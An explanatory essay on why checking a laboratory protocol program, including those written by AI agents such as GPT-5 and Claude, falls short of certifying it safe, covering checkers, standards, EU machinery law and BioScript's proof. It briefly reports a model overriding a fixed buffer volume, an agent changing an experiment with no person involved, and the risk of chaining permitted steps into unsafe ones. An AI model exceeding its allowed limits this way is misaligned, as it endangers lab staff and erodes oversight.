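# Why checking a laboratory protocol program does not certify it as safe

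## Protocols as programs, and what a checker does with them

A laboratory protocol is a set of instructions for carrying out an experiment, including the materials, amounts, order of steps, temperatures and times. Scientists have traditionally written protocols for other people to follow. A protocol program gives the instructions as code or structured steps that laboratory machines can execute. A mistake in the program can waste samples, break an instrument or injure someone, so some laboratories use a checker, which is software that inspects the program, or the actions it triggers, and passes or flags it. A pass establishes less than certification, in which an independent body formally attests that something meets stated requirements for a stated use, and how much less depends on what the checker examined.

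### From written procedure to program

A person can follow an instruction like "add some buffer", but a machine needs a number, a unit and a location, which someone or something has to supply. Often a scientist does this directly. In the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, engineers wrap each instrument's own commands in short Python functions. A student can then write a single line to dose a solid, and the function handles the door, the robot arm and the rest of the work (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024, *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*).

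Other groups write protocols in languages designed for them. The Chemputer, a modular synthesis robot from 2019, led to XDL, the Chemical Description Language. *Universal peptide synthesis via solid-phase methods fused with chemputation* describes an XDL script as a list of steps, such as Add and Filter, that both a chemist and a machine can read. *Reaction blueprints and logical control flow for parallelized chiral synthesis* places XDL in the middle of three levels of chemical programming. The level below consists of commands for a particular machine, and the level above consists of "blueprints", reusable procedures that work much like functions in ordinary code. A compiler translates the XDL script into the machine's commands.

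The translation can also start from plain prose. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first repairs the written protocol, then turns it into a graph of operations and applies fixed rules that expand the graph into 26 standard types of action. An instruction to add 100 µL of dye to every occupied well is one operation in the first graph and 17 transfers after the expansion. Device-specific software converts the actions into code for whichever of 45 instruments can perform them, and a person does the steps that no instrument supports.

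Language models were already being used for this work in 2023, when Coscientist planned and ran chemical experiments. In *BioPlanner*, O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 convert 100 published biology protocols into pseudocode, an informal kind of code. A laboratory scientist checked the results line by line and found that 59 needed no edits; the most common error was missing units. By 2026, newer systems were writing programs for experiments that run for days. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a Python program for a whole optimisation campaign, lets the program run the repetitive part, and intervenes when the results need interpretation. In one five-day campaign of 23 experiments, it raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30% to 59%.

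Researchers still translate some protocols by hand, which *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) describes as a bottleneck that returns whenever they introduce a new experiment or change an old one. *PRISM* (2026) lists the typical faults in models' drafts as missing parameters, physically impossible steps and steps in the wrong order. *Safe-SDL* (2026) calls the underlying problem the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", meaning that a model can be fluent in the language of procedures but lack the understanding of materials and physical limits that a researcher gets from training and experience.

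### How a self-driving laboratory runs the program

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines run it, and the results guide the next choice. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) break this cycle into four steps: translate an objective into operations, execute them, collect measurements and device states, and use that evidence to make the next decision.

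The important point for checking is where this cycle turns text into movement. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) puts a driver there that engineers have reviewed beforehand. The driver wraps one instrument and offers a fixed list of single-action commands, such as dispensing a given volume. An AI agent can combine these commands into a protocol, but it cannot rewrite the driver during an experiment.

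Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a similar division of labour at scale in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, designed plates of 384 small wells for making a protein without living cells. A schema, a formal template that limits such things as reagents, volumes and plate layout, screened each design. Software then converted the designs that passed into runs on Ginkgo Bioworks' robots in Boston. The laboratory ran 480 of these plates in six months. Ginkgo's staff, not GPT-5, wrote all of the robots' underlying workflows, because the team wanted to limit the model's designs to those the laboratory could already run. People also prepared the reagents and loaded the machines.

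### An illustration: dose, dissolve, heat, spin

The program below is invented and is meant to measure how much of a solid dissolves. Its equipment resembles the Hein Lab's, where a robot arm carries vials between a solid-dosing device, a syringe pump, a hotplate and a centrifuge.

1. Open the door of the dosing device, put an empty, uncapped vial inside and close the door.
2. Dose 5 mg of the solid into the vial.
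3. Open the door, take the vial out and add 2 mL of ethanol from the syringe pump.
4. Heat the vial on the hotplate at 50 °C for 10 minutes.
5. Let the vial cool to room temperature, then cap it.
6. Put the vial in the centrifuge with a counterweight opposite, and spin it at 2,500 revolutions per minute for 2 minutes.

The program looks harmless, and as written it probably is. But whether it is all right depends on at least six separate questions, and a checker that settles one of them may be no help with another.

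A parser checks whether code is well formed by testing it against the grammar of the language, so it can catch a slip such as writing "50" without a unit. *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2026) describes a parser that finds syntax errors, badly defined units and missing hardware or reagents. A language model translated 150 published procedures into XDL, with up to six rounds of correction for each. The parser accepted 149 of the programs (99.33%), but only 142 (94.67%) also passed a comparison with the original text and a simulated run, so seven well-formed programs failed a later check. According to the paper, even the full set of checks does not guarantee that a program is complete or accurate.

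Whether the values lie within each device's range depends on the particular machine. Li and colleagues list one centrifuge that accepts 100 to 3,000 revolutions per minute and another that accepts 100 to 4,200. If step 6 were changed to 3,500, the same program would be out of range on the first centrifuge and acceptable on the second. The check takes little effort and is reliable provided that the table of limits matches the instrument on the bench.

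Order is harder to check because each step can be fine by itself. Wattoo and colleagues report that the glass door of a dosing device has broken because a programmer forgot the command to open it. Their tool handles such cases with preconditions, which are facts that must hold before an action may start. For example, the arm may enter a device only if the door is open, and a vial may go into the centrifuge only if it has a stopper and contains both a solid and a liquid. The Biology Protocol Language, which *Towards autonomous biology* introduces, builds a similar idea into the language. Its compiler tracks the state of every container and rejects physically impossible operations before anything moves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns more generally that an AI system may combine individually permitted operations into an unsafe sequence. In the illustration, moving the capping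 from step 5 to before step 4 would mean heating a closed vial, and pressure would build up inside it. Since capping and heating are each allowed, a checker needs a rule about the combination to catch this error.

A setting within a device's range may still not suit the material. Li and colleagues give 25 to 105 °C as the range of one heating device, which allows a setting of 90 °C, but ethanol boils at about 78 °C. A checker can catch this problem only if someone has linked the temperature in step 4 to the liquid in step 3. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a design in which a simulation enforces such rules before the run, using tables of chemical compatibility as well as limits on container volume and stirring speed.

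Even if all of that is in order, the result may still be scientifically worthless. If the solid needs an hour to dissolve, heating it for ten minutes will give a neat but wrong figure for its solubility. Li and colleagues note that direct translation can produce valid code for an invalid experiment, and their test set includes protocols in which a single plausible change, such as incubating at 4 °C instead of 37 °C, spoils the science. In one of the GPT-5 plates, the model's code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, so every well contained only glucose and ribose. The design had passed the schema and the robots ran it, but the plate made no protein.

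The last question is whether the room is set up as the program assumes. Step 1 depends on an empty vial in the expected slot, and step 3 depends on the bottle at the pump containing ethanol rather than water. None of this is in the code. Möller and colleagues partly address this by requiring a technician on site to certify the physical layout of the vials before any chemistry can begin, even though their software has already compared the planned conditions with the live limits of the equipment. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, sample mix-ups and silent failures among the differences between biological experiments and the software that describes them.

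### Where a checker's tests come from, and when they run

A knowledge-driven checker applies rules, reference tables or models that people have written down, such as the centrifuge limits or the schema for the GPT-5 plates. A data-driven checker relies on judgments that software has learned from examples, records or text, and in this field it is usually a language model acting as a reviewer. Pagel and colleagues use both kinds. Their parser and simulator are knowledge-driven, while a language model compares the finished program with the original procedure and looks for steps that are missing or out of order, a task that would be difficult to write rules for.

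The distinction between data-driven and knowledge-driven checkers is not always sharp. Wattoo and colleagues found some of their rules by mining three months of recorded robot commands, which resembles a data-driven approach. They then wrote the rules out explicitly, and where a mined rule conflicted with what the laboratory's researchers told them about safety, they followed the researchers. The finished checker is knowledge-driven because a person can read and dispute every rule in it.

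Checks before and during a run can catch different problems. A check before the run examines the plan, so a step that requests 50 °C passes if 50 °C is allowed. A check during the run can compare the plan with instrument readings and detect that the hotplate has gone on to 70 °C. LabCompiler checks protocols at the planning stage. It tests every automated step against the device's limits, then uses a simulator where one exists. For instruments without a simulator, it tests the command against a contract, which Canty and Abolhasani (2024), in *Reproducibility in automated chemistry laboratories using computer science abstractions*, define as the formal statement of what information an action needs, what it may do and how it reports the result. They note that a contract for transferring liquid might cover the source, destination and amount but omit the fact that the pipette is now contaminated.

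Wattoo and colleagues' tool works during the run. It intercepts each command, tests the preconditions, and lets the command through if they hold. It then compares the state the devices report with the state the command should have produced. This adds about 0.03 seconds, or 1.5%, and about 2 seconds when the tool also simulates the arm's path. If the tool finds a violation, it stops the experiment. Stopping is not always safe, and Wattoo and colleagues give the example of a passer-by bumping into an arm left holding a volatile substance. Zhang and colleagues propose combining both kinds of timing, with monitoring that stays active through long waits for heating and cooling, but they have not yet validated the design on hardware.

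### Four outcomes, and two ways of counting them

Any checker that passes or flags programs can flag a faulty program, pass a sound one, flag a sound one by mistake, or miss a faulty one. For example, if 20 of 200 hypothetical variants of the dose-dissolve-heat-spin program are faulty and a checker flags 30 variants, at least 10 of those flags are mistakes.

| | Program is acceptable | Program is faulty |
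|---|---|---|
| Checker passes it | Correct pass: 165 | Miss: 5 |
| Checker flags it | False positive: 15 | Correct flag: 15 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 15 out of 30, or 50%. Recall is the share of faulty programs that the checker flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision matters to whoever has to respond to the flags, but recall matters more to people working near the equipment, who could be injured by a fault the checker misses. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either measure. This checker is right about 180 of the 200 programs, but a checker that passes every program would also be right about 180, with a recall of zero.

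To fill in such a table, somebody has to find out by other means which programs were faulty, and what counts as faulty depends on which of the six questions they are asking. Published results seldom include all four numbers. Smith and colleagues report that 2 of their 480 executed plates had fundamental design flaws. (In the other flawed plate, the model had tried to override a fixed buffer volume, and the wells received more liquid than the design allowed. The team then tightened the schema.) That impressive figure, about 0.4%, is the share of passed designs that people later found to be bad, which is neither precision nor recall. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed the schema. Without a count of how many of the failed designs were faulty, nobody can work out how well the schema separated faulty designs from sound ones.

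## What it would mean to certify a protocol

A laboratory that had all four numbers for its checker could work out how much confidence a pass justifies, but it still could not call the program certified. Certification has an official definition, and most of its requirements concern things outside both the program and the checker.

### What a certificate consists of

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but leaves certification to independent bodies. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment*, such a body gives its assurance in a written certificate, which can cover a product, process, service or system. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard published with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the terms.

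This vocabulary defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". Everyone in a laboratory may expect that nobody will heat a closed vial, but an assessor cannot attest that this expectation is met until someone has written it down. A requirement can be general, such as "the procedure must not expose staff to solvent vapour", in which case an inspector has to use professional judgement to apply it. The object under assessment can be almost anything, including a process, a design or a set of data, so the vocabulary does not rule out certifying a protocol program.

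Independence is a harder condition to meet. ISO/IEC call an assessment first-party if the provider of the object carries it out, and second-party if someone who wants to use the object does. It is third-party only if the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the object. A consultant who works under the provider's control is not independent. By these definitions, a laboratory that runs a checker on its own agent's programs is making a first-party assessment, however good the checker is.

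A certificate is an attestation, meaning a statement, based on a decision, that the object has been shown to fulfil the requirements. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces this ISO/IEC definition along with a note that such a statement gives no legal guarantee by itself. According to the note, "certification" refers only to attestation by a third party, while attestation by a first party is a "declaration". The technician in Möller and colleagues' laboratory who certifies the layout of the vials is therefore making a declaration in ISO/IEC's terms, though it may be very useful.

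ISO/IEC defines verification as confirming that a claim is true, typically a claim about past events or results already obtained. It defines validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Both need objective evidence. These meanings are narrower than in engineering, where verification usually means testing a program against its specification and validation means testing whether the specification suits the purpose. An assessor can verify that a hotplate stayed below 55 °C in the last 50 runs, but can only validate the claim that the next program will be safe on it. A newly generated protocol also has no past runs of its own to use as evidence.

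Certifying the invented dose-dissolve-heat-spin program would take much more than checking it. The program's author would need to write down the requirements, for example that no step heats a capped vial and that no liquid comes within 10 °C of its boiling point. The certificate's scope would specify the hotplate, the centrifuge, the solvent, the largest volume and the kinds of solid. The evidence might include calibration records, an analysis of what could go wrong and some supervised runs. Someone outside the laboratory would have to judge that evidence, and someone inside it would have to be responsible for ensuring that the program is run only within the scope.

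The certificate would also need a way to expire, because a new centrifuge, a different solvent or an update to the robot's software could make the evidence out of date. ISO/IEC added "expiry" and "restoration" to their vocabulary in 2020. According to ISO/IEC (2021), a standard on marks of conformity, third-party marks rest on schemes that include surveillance, meaning continued assessment after the first decision. A checker's pass comes with no expiry, restoration or surveillance unless the laboratory supplies them.

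### What existing regimes attach to

Several established regimes apply to parts of an automated laboratory. The table shows what each would cover if a laboratory ran the invented program.

| Regime | What it attaches to | What it would cover here |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety functions that rely on electronics or software | A cut-out that switches off an overheating hotplate |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and the cells that integrators build around them | The guarding and stopping of an industrial robot arm |
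| IEC 61010 | Electrical equipment for measurement, control and laboratory use | The hotplate and the centrifuge as devices |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | The competence of testing and calibration laboratories | The laboratory's ability to produce a reliable solubility figure |
| 29 CFR 1910.1450 | US employers whose staff use hazardous chemicals in laboratories | The exposure of staff to the solvent and the solid |

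None of them certifies a single, newly generated protocol. The reasons differ, and some of the regimes come closer than others.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four integrity levels according to how rarely they fail dangerously. For a function in continuous use, level 2 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. A hotplate cut-out at that level works the same way whichever program is running, which is valuable when nobody knows what the next program will be. But the cut-out protects only against the hazard its designers had in mind. If they set it at 120 °C to prevent a fire, it will not stop a program from heating ethanol in a capped vial to 90 °C.

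The equipment standards have the same strength and limit. The part of IEC 61010 on centrifuges, for example, covers whether the casing will contain the fragments if a rotor bursts. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, comes closer to the actual work because it requires the integrator to assess the risks of a whole robot application, including the tool and whatever the robot handles, which could be a vial of solvent. But the integrator does this when designing the cell, perhaps months before an agent writes a program for it.

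ISO/IEC 17025 comes closest to addressing whether the experiment is scientifically sound. A laboratory that follows it must validate the methods it develops, and must revalidate a method if a change affects the original validation. So if an agent shortened a heating step from an hour to ten minutes, the laboratory would have to check whether the result still held. But the laboratory makes that judgment itself, since the outside body accredits the laboratory rather than the method. The standard also concerns whether results can be trusted rather than whether anyone gets hurt.

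The US laboratory standard is the only one of the five that provides for somebody to approve a particular procedure before it starts. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires an employer to write a Chemical Hygiene Plan, name the people responsible for it and review it at least once a year. The plan must state which operations need prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee. (OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*, the workplace safety agency's own page for the standard, lists no amendment after March 2012.)

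Under this provision, the employer chooses when approval is required, so a laboratory could require it for every AI-written protocol or only for a few especially dangerous operations. Either way, the approval is a first-party decision. The plan concerns health hazards from chemicals, so someone approving a protocol under it need not consider a broken door or a worthless solubility figure.

### The European machinery rules

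The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive, is the law that comes closest to regulating a learned checker. It applies from 20 January 2027. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that there is no transitional phase, so manufacturers must use the old directive through 19 January.

The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A safety component can be software alone. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but according to a European Parliament summary, six categories need third-party assessment. Four are mechanical products, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions,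 and machines with such systems built in.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) lists three ways to carry out the assessment. An outside body can examine a type of machine, after which the manufacturer makes sure that production matches it. The body can instead assess the manufacturer's whole quality system or verify an individual unit. Unit verification shows that European law already has a procedure for one-off objects, so being unique does not by itself rule out certifying a protocol. The pace is a bigger obstacle, because a buyer may use a one-off machine for years, whereas the laboratory that ran GPT-5's designs got through between two and three plates a day.

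A language model that screens protocols for hazards might need third-party assessment, but there are at least three doubts. First, a checker that protects only samples and instruments is not a safety component, because the definition concerns the safety of persons. Second, the regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is open to argument whether the term covers a model that stops learning before installation. Third, the regulation excludes machinery specially designed and built for research for temporary use in laboratories. A university's custom-built rig may therefore fall outside the law altogether, although a commercial robot that the university buys does not.

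Where the regulation does apply, it covers the machine and its control system. The European Union requires that a self-evolving control system never cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The system must also be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer or user keeps for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. In effect, the machine's behaviour may vary within a fixed boundary, and the manufacturer must show that the machine stays inside it.

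A new protocol inside the boundary does not trigger a new assessment. The law requires one only for a "substantial modification", which is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that makes certain additional protection necessary, such as guards that involve altering the machine's safety controls. A program that heats a capped vial creates a hazard, but it could easily fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

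The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package to simplify the rules on AI, amended the machinery regulation in July 2026. AI safety components in machines had been due to come directly under the AI Act's requirements as well. The amendment leaves them mainly to machinery law and requires the European Commission to add matching AI requirements there, which must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French occupational risk body, notes that harmonised AI standards for machinery are not yet available. Certifico's *Regulation on machinery* (2026) lists just one other amending regulation, which deals with emergency procedures.

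The same package changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component, and the new definition may treat a model that checks protocols differently from one that writes them. According to the package's preamble, an AI system has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and automation alone does not count. That description seems to cover a model that checks for hazards but not one that writes protocols. However, the definition itself also includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety, which could arguably cover a model that writes bad protocols.

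### Standards for autonomous laboratories

Standards bodies and companies are also working on autonomous laboratories specifically, but so far they have concentrated on getting instruments and software to work together. For example, *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out four planned standards, covering sample handling, instrument control, data, and the connection of algorithms to laboratories. When NIST last updated this account, in September 2025, its staff were developing precursors to these standards on a robotic platform that makes metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials.

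NIST aptly compares its planned standard for sample holders to USB-C, the common connector for phones and computers. Standard holders would make it much cheaper to replace one instrument with another, but a laboratory could follow all four standards and still run a dangerous experiment.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released its Model Hardware Standard (MHS) as a research preview on 27 August 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists*). The core of MHS is a standard driver that lets an AI agent read or set a value, such as a temperature. Users can add notes in ordinary language about things the code does not show, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

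These limits are a real safety measure. QuEra, a quantum computing company that tested MHS, reports that its system enforces them at the hardware interface, independently of the model. But they give the same kind of protection as the hotplate's cut-out, and MHS comes with no certificate even for that. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* says the company is still building safety evaluations with its partners, will make the standard open source later, and considers expert oversight necessary because Claude's physical reasoning is limited. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a critical blog essay from elmerdata.ai, reports finding no independent security evaluation and no conformance suite (a set of tests that check whether a driver follows the specification).

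A conformance suite would still not assess the experiment itself. The essay's example is a trial at Carnegie Mellon University, where an agent used MHS to measure how a response changed with dye concentration. The researchers first created six faults, including a missing plate and an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all six before any device moved. The agent then ran the experiment and judged the resulting curve too poor. With no person involved in the decision, it discarded the plate and started again with the highest concentration cut from 200 to 100 µg/mL.

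The researchers had designed the workflow to allow this, and an expert would probably have made the same choice. But elmerdata.ai notes that the published account does not describe how they decided what the agent could change, how much material it could use, or when it had to ask someone. Permission to operate an instrument settles none of these questions. SiLA 2 and OPC UA LADS, the older interface standards that the essay mentions, describe what instruments can do and also leave such decisions to the laboratory.

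### Safety cases, and programs that keep changing

If no existing certificate fits, a laboratory can write its own safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have used safety cases for decades. The laboratory would divide its main claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

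For the invented program, the main claim might be that running it in a given laboratory carries no more than an agreed risk of injuring anyone. One smaller claim would be that the vial is always open during heating, and passing a check on the order of the steps would be good evidence for it. Another would be that the bottle at the pump contains ethanol. The check would not be evidence of that, so the laboratory would need something else, such as a barcode scan or a technician's signature.

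A known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent assessor is supposed to guard against this bias, but a laboratory that writes and approves its own safety case lacks that protection.

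Safety cases and certificates work best when the object they cover stays the same. An assessor can spend months on a design because the result holds for every unit the manufacturer builds to it. The July 2026 amendment to the EU's AI rules relies on this reasoning for systems already on sale. Further units of the same type need no additional certification as long as the design remains unchanged. If a model rewrites a program for every experiment, the assessor would have to start again each time.

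The program may even change after it has passed. The laboratory automation company Automata (2026) describes a run in which a robot arm could not find a rack of tubes. The company's software queried Claude, which located the rack with the cameras and proposed a recovery. The software then assessed the proposal, replanned the run and continued without the operator's involvement. This is a sensible way to deal with misplaced labware, to which Automata attributes about 80% of the errors involving its robot arm. But a certificate for the original program would not cover the steps the software added.

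One response is to stop the program from changing. QuEra had an agent develop a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency after a disturbance. The controller is an ordinary script that people can inspect, and it runs without a language model deciding each step. According to elmerdata.ai, it succeeded in 695 of 700 trials across seven kinds of disturbance, and in the other five it did not falsely report success. An assessor could treat this script like any other fixed design, even though an AI system wrote it. This approach works for a task that a laboratory repeats hundreds of times, but it does not help much in a laboratory meant to run a different experiment every day.

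The alternative is to make the safety argument about everything that stays the same: the instruments, the permitted reagents, the limits and the checker. Its main claim would be that any program the checker passes is acceptably safe in this laboratory. Ren and colleagues' fixed drivers and Ginkgo's fixed workflows already partly follow this approach, and the European rules on self-evolving control systems follow a similar logic.

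To certify a protocol as safe, a laboratory would need evidence that the checker's rules cover the important hazards, that the checker applies those rules correctly and that the room matches the checker's assumptions. A formal proof, like the one for the laboratory programming language BioScript, could support the claim that the checker applies its rules correctly. Test runs could support the broader claim that approved protocols are safe, but showing that hazards are rare would take a very large number of runs. The evidence would apply only to the version of the checker that the laboratory tested. If the checker is a language model and its vendor replaces it with a newer one, the laboratory would have to reassess every claim that depends on the old model.

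## What a formal proof about a protocol establishes

BioScript is a programming language for laboratory chips that move droplets of liquid across a grid of electrodes. Its checker comes with a mathematical proof that no program it accepts will ever perform certain unsafe operations. This is probably the strongest guarantee anyone has published for a protocol check, because the proof covers every run the program could have, while a test run shows only that nothing went wrong that time. But the proof uses a narrow definition of "unsafe", taken from a table of chemical groups that two US agencies built mainly for dealing with spills and storage.

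### From chemicals to types

On these chips, switching on the electrode beside a droplet pulls the droplet onto it, so software can move, merge, split and store samples of a few microlitres. *BioScript* (Ott, Loveless and colleagues, 2018) describes a language whose instructions read much like a recipe, such as one to mix water with blood for 10 seconds. Before the compiler turns a program into electrode commands, it checks whether the program would combine dangerous chemicals.

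A list of every dangerous pair of chemicals would be impractical. The Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration have catalogued about 9,800 chemicals, which makes about 48 million possible pairs. For many of them, there is little published information about how they react. The agencies therefore sort the chemicals into 68 reactivity groups, such as ethers, nitriles and strong bases. According to CAMEO Chemicals' *Browse Reactive Group Datasheets*, the agencies' online list, members of a group typically react in similar ways because their structures are similar. This leaves 2,346 pairs of groups to assess, including each group paired with itself.

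BioScript treats these groups as types. In ordinary programming, a type is a label such as "number" or "text", and a compiler can use it to reject a program that multiplies a number by a word. In BioScript, ethanol has the type "Alcohols and Polyols". Many chemicals belong to several groups, so a material can have a union type, which is a set of groups. The materials in Ott and colleagues' test programs belonged to about three groups on average.

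Union types also account for leftover reagents. *BioScript* (Ott, Loveless and colleagues, 2021), a revised account of the same work, gives the example of an acid and a base that react to make salt water. Some of each remains unreacted, and in a tiny droplet even traces may matter. BioScript therefore gives the mixture all the groups of both inputs, plus those of any new products. As a program adds reagents to a droplet, the droplet's list of groups can grow but never shrink.

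The last ingredient is the table, which has an entry for each pair of groups. To fill in an entry, Ott and colleagues' software in effect mixed every chemical in one group with every chemical in the other. If the agencies' data listed any of those mixtures as "Incompatible", the software marked the whole pair as hazardous. The agencies' intermediate verdict, "Caution", does not by this description make an entry hazardous. If the pair was not hazardous, the software used a commercial chemistry library to assign groups to any new products, and the entry lists those groups along with the original two. Building the table took 31 minutes, and the compiler can reuse it for every program.

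### The mixing rule, and two programs

The rule for mixing fluid *a* with fluid *b* to make *c* looks like this, in slightly simplified notation:

```
Γ, X ⊢ a : {A₁, …, Aₘ}     Γ, X ⊢ b : {B₁, …, Bₙ}     Γ, X ⊢ t : real number
table(Aᵢ, Bⱼ) ⊆ Γ(c)   for every i and every j
─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
Γ, X ⊢ c := mix a with b for t,   leaving (X \ {a, b}) ∪ {c}
```

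The conclusion below the line follows if all the conditions above it hold. Γ records the type of each variable, X is the set of fluids the program has not yet used up, and ⊢ means the checker can draw the conclusion on its right from the information on its left.

In words, a program may mix *a* with *b* if both are materials that are still available, the mixing time is a number, and the table has an acceptable entry for every pairing of one of *a*'s groups with one of *b*'s. The type of *c* must include every group listed in those entries. Mixing uses up *a* and *b* and produces *c*. A hazardous entry has no value, so the condition on the second line cannot hold, and the compiler rejects the program. If *a* and *b* each belong to three groups, all nine pairings must be acceptable.

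Ott and colleagues illustrate the rule with two programs based on published routes to acetaminophen, a common painkiller. The program that passes mixes hydroxylamine hydrochloride with toluene, then heats the mixture at 105 °C for 24 hours. The compiler looks up the groups of both materials, finds no hazardous entry for any pairing, and gives the mixture a type. The heating step involves no second material, so the compiler looks up nothing more.

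The program that fails has three mixing steps:

1. It mixes acetic acid with tetrahydrofuran. The groups here are carboxylic acids and ethers, and the table allows the mixture. The droplet now carries both groups.
2. It adds water. The table allows this too, and the droplet now carries the group for water as well.
3. It adds acetonitrile, a nitrile. The compiler has to compare nitriles with every group the droplet has accumulated, and one of the pairings, with water, is hazardous. The compiler can find no type for the result.

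The compiler rejects the entire program before any droplet moves, even though the first two steps were acceptable. The scientist does not have to write these types by hand. The compiler turns the rules into logical constraints and passes them to a general-purpose solver, which took 1.6 seconds on average in the tests.

### What the soundness result says

To prove anything about running programs, Ott and colleagues first needed a mathematical model of a run. In their model, a mix can go ahead only if both fluids still exist and their interaction is safe. Otherwise no rule applies, and the program is "stuck". They then proved two lemmas about programs that pass the check:

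- **Progress.** The program has either finished or can take another step, provided that each available fluid really belongs to the groups in its type.
- **Preservation.** After any step, what remains of the program would still pass the check, and the fluids still match their types.

Applying the two lemmas in turn at each step shows that an accepted program never gets stuck, so it never attempts an unsafe mix or uses a fluid it has already used up. The checker is therefore sound, meaning that it never passes a program that violates its specification.

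Ott and colleagues add that incorrect programs cannot pass, which restates soundness and does not mean that every safe program passes. They also prove completeness, meaning that the compiler will find suitable types for a program whenever such types exist. This does not rule out false alarms, because a harmless program may have no suitable types. Soundness also does not guarantee that the droplet will contain any acetaminophen at the end, or that the program will finish, since a program that loops forever can always take another step.

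The proof also assumes that the table is a conservative approximation of real chemistry, meaning that it may treat safe mixtures as dangerous but never the reverse. If two real chemicals would react dangerously, the table must mark their groups as hazardous. If they would not, it must list the groups of whatever they produce. The lemmas show what follows if the table is conservative. Chemists have to determine whether it is, because a proof about the programming language cannot establish that.

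The reagents also have to be labeled correctly for the proof to apply. The scientist declares which chemicals the program will use, and the compiler derives their types from those names. If someone fills the water reservoir with bleach, the proof is still valid, but it no longer describes the chip on the bench.

The guarantee covers only programs that the checker has accepted, and a laboratory may also run others. Chemists sometimes need a hazardous reaction, so the 2021 version lets the programmer override its warnings and run the program anyway. A laboratory relying on the proof therefore also needs a record of who overrode a warning and when.

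Ott and colleagues tested the checker on descriptions of five real incidents, and it rejected all five. Three came from the American Industrial Hygiene Association. In the fourth, someone had combined two swimming-pool chemicals and produced a toxic gas, and in the fifth, a student's mixture had exploded. The checker also accepted all 14 assays (laboratory test procedures) that Ott and colleagues knew to be safe, although the results table in the 2018 paper lists 13 of them and the one in the 2021 paper lists 12.

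These results are encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Even if the 14 safe assays were a random sample of harmless protocols, a checker that wrongly rejected 19% of harmless protocols would have a 5% chance of accepting all 14. The five incidents are even weaker evidence about rare hazards, because they were already known and could be described as a simple mixture. They test the table rather than the proof, which would be just as valid if the table had missed all five.

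### What the table leaves out

The agencies built their groups into the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, a free program that predicts what might happen if chemicals mix. The program has a good reputation and, according to *Expanded Chemical Reactivity Worksheet (CRW4) for determining chemical compatibility*, was downloaded more than 200,000 times in the three years after its third version came out in 2012. But it has openly documented limits, and BioScript inherits most of them.

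Johnson and Farr's *CRW 2.0* describes how NOAA compiled an earlier version of the table, which had 43 groups. The compilers chose 4 to 10 representative chemicals for each group and searched the literature for hazardous reactions between them, but did no new laboratory work. The predictions assume concentrated solutions, pure solids or a substantial amount of gas. They exclude reactions that need temperatures above 100 °C or pressures above three atmospheres, because the aim was to cover conditions likely in storage or a spill.

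The program that Ott and colleagues present as safe heats its mixture to 105 °C, which is slightly hotter than the table covers, unless the agencies widened the temperature range when they expanded the table to 68 groups. The compiler does not check the program's temperature against that range, so it would also have accepted 150 °C.

The check also does not account for quantity or concentration. The rejected program used 10 microlitres of each liquid, and it would have been rejected at 10 litres as well. The group "Acids, Carboxylic" includes both household vinegar and pure acetic acid, which contain the same acid at very different concentrations. Johnson and Farr also note that the worksheet gives no information about how fast a reaction goes or how much heat it releases, which often determines whether the reaction is an accident or a routine step.

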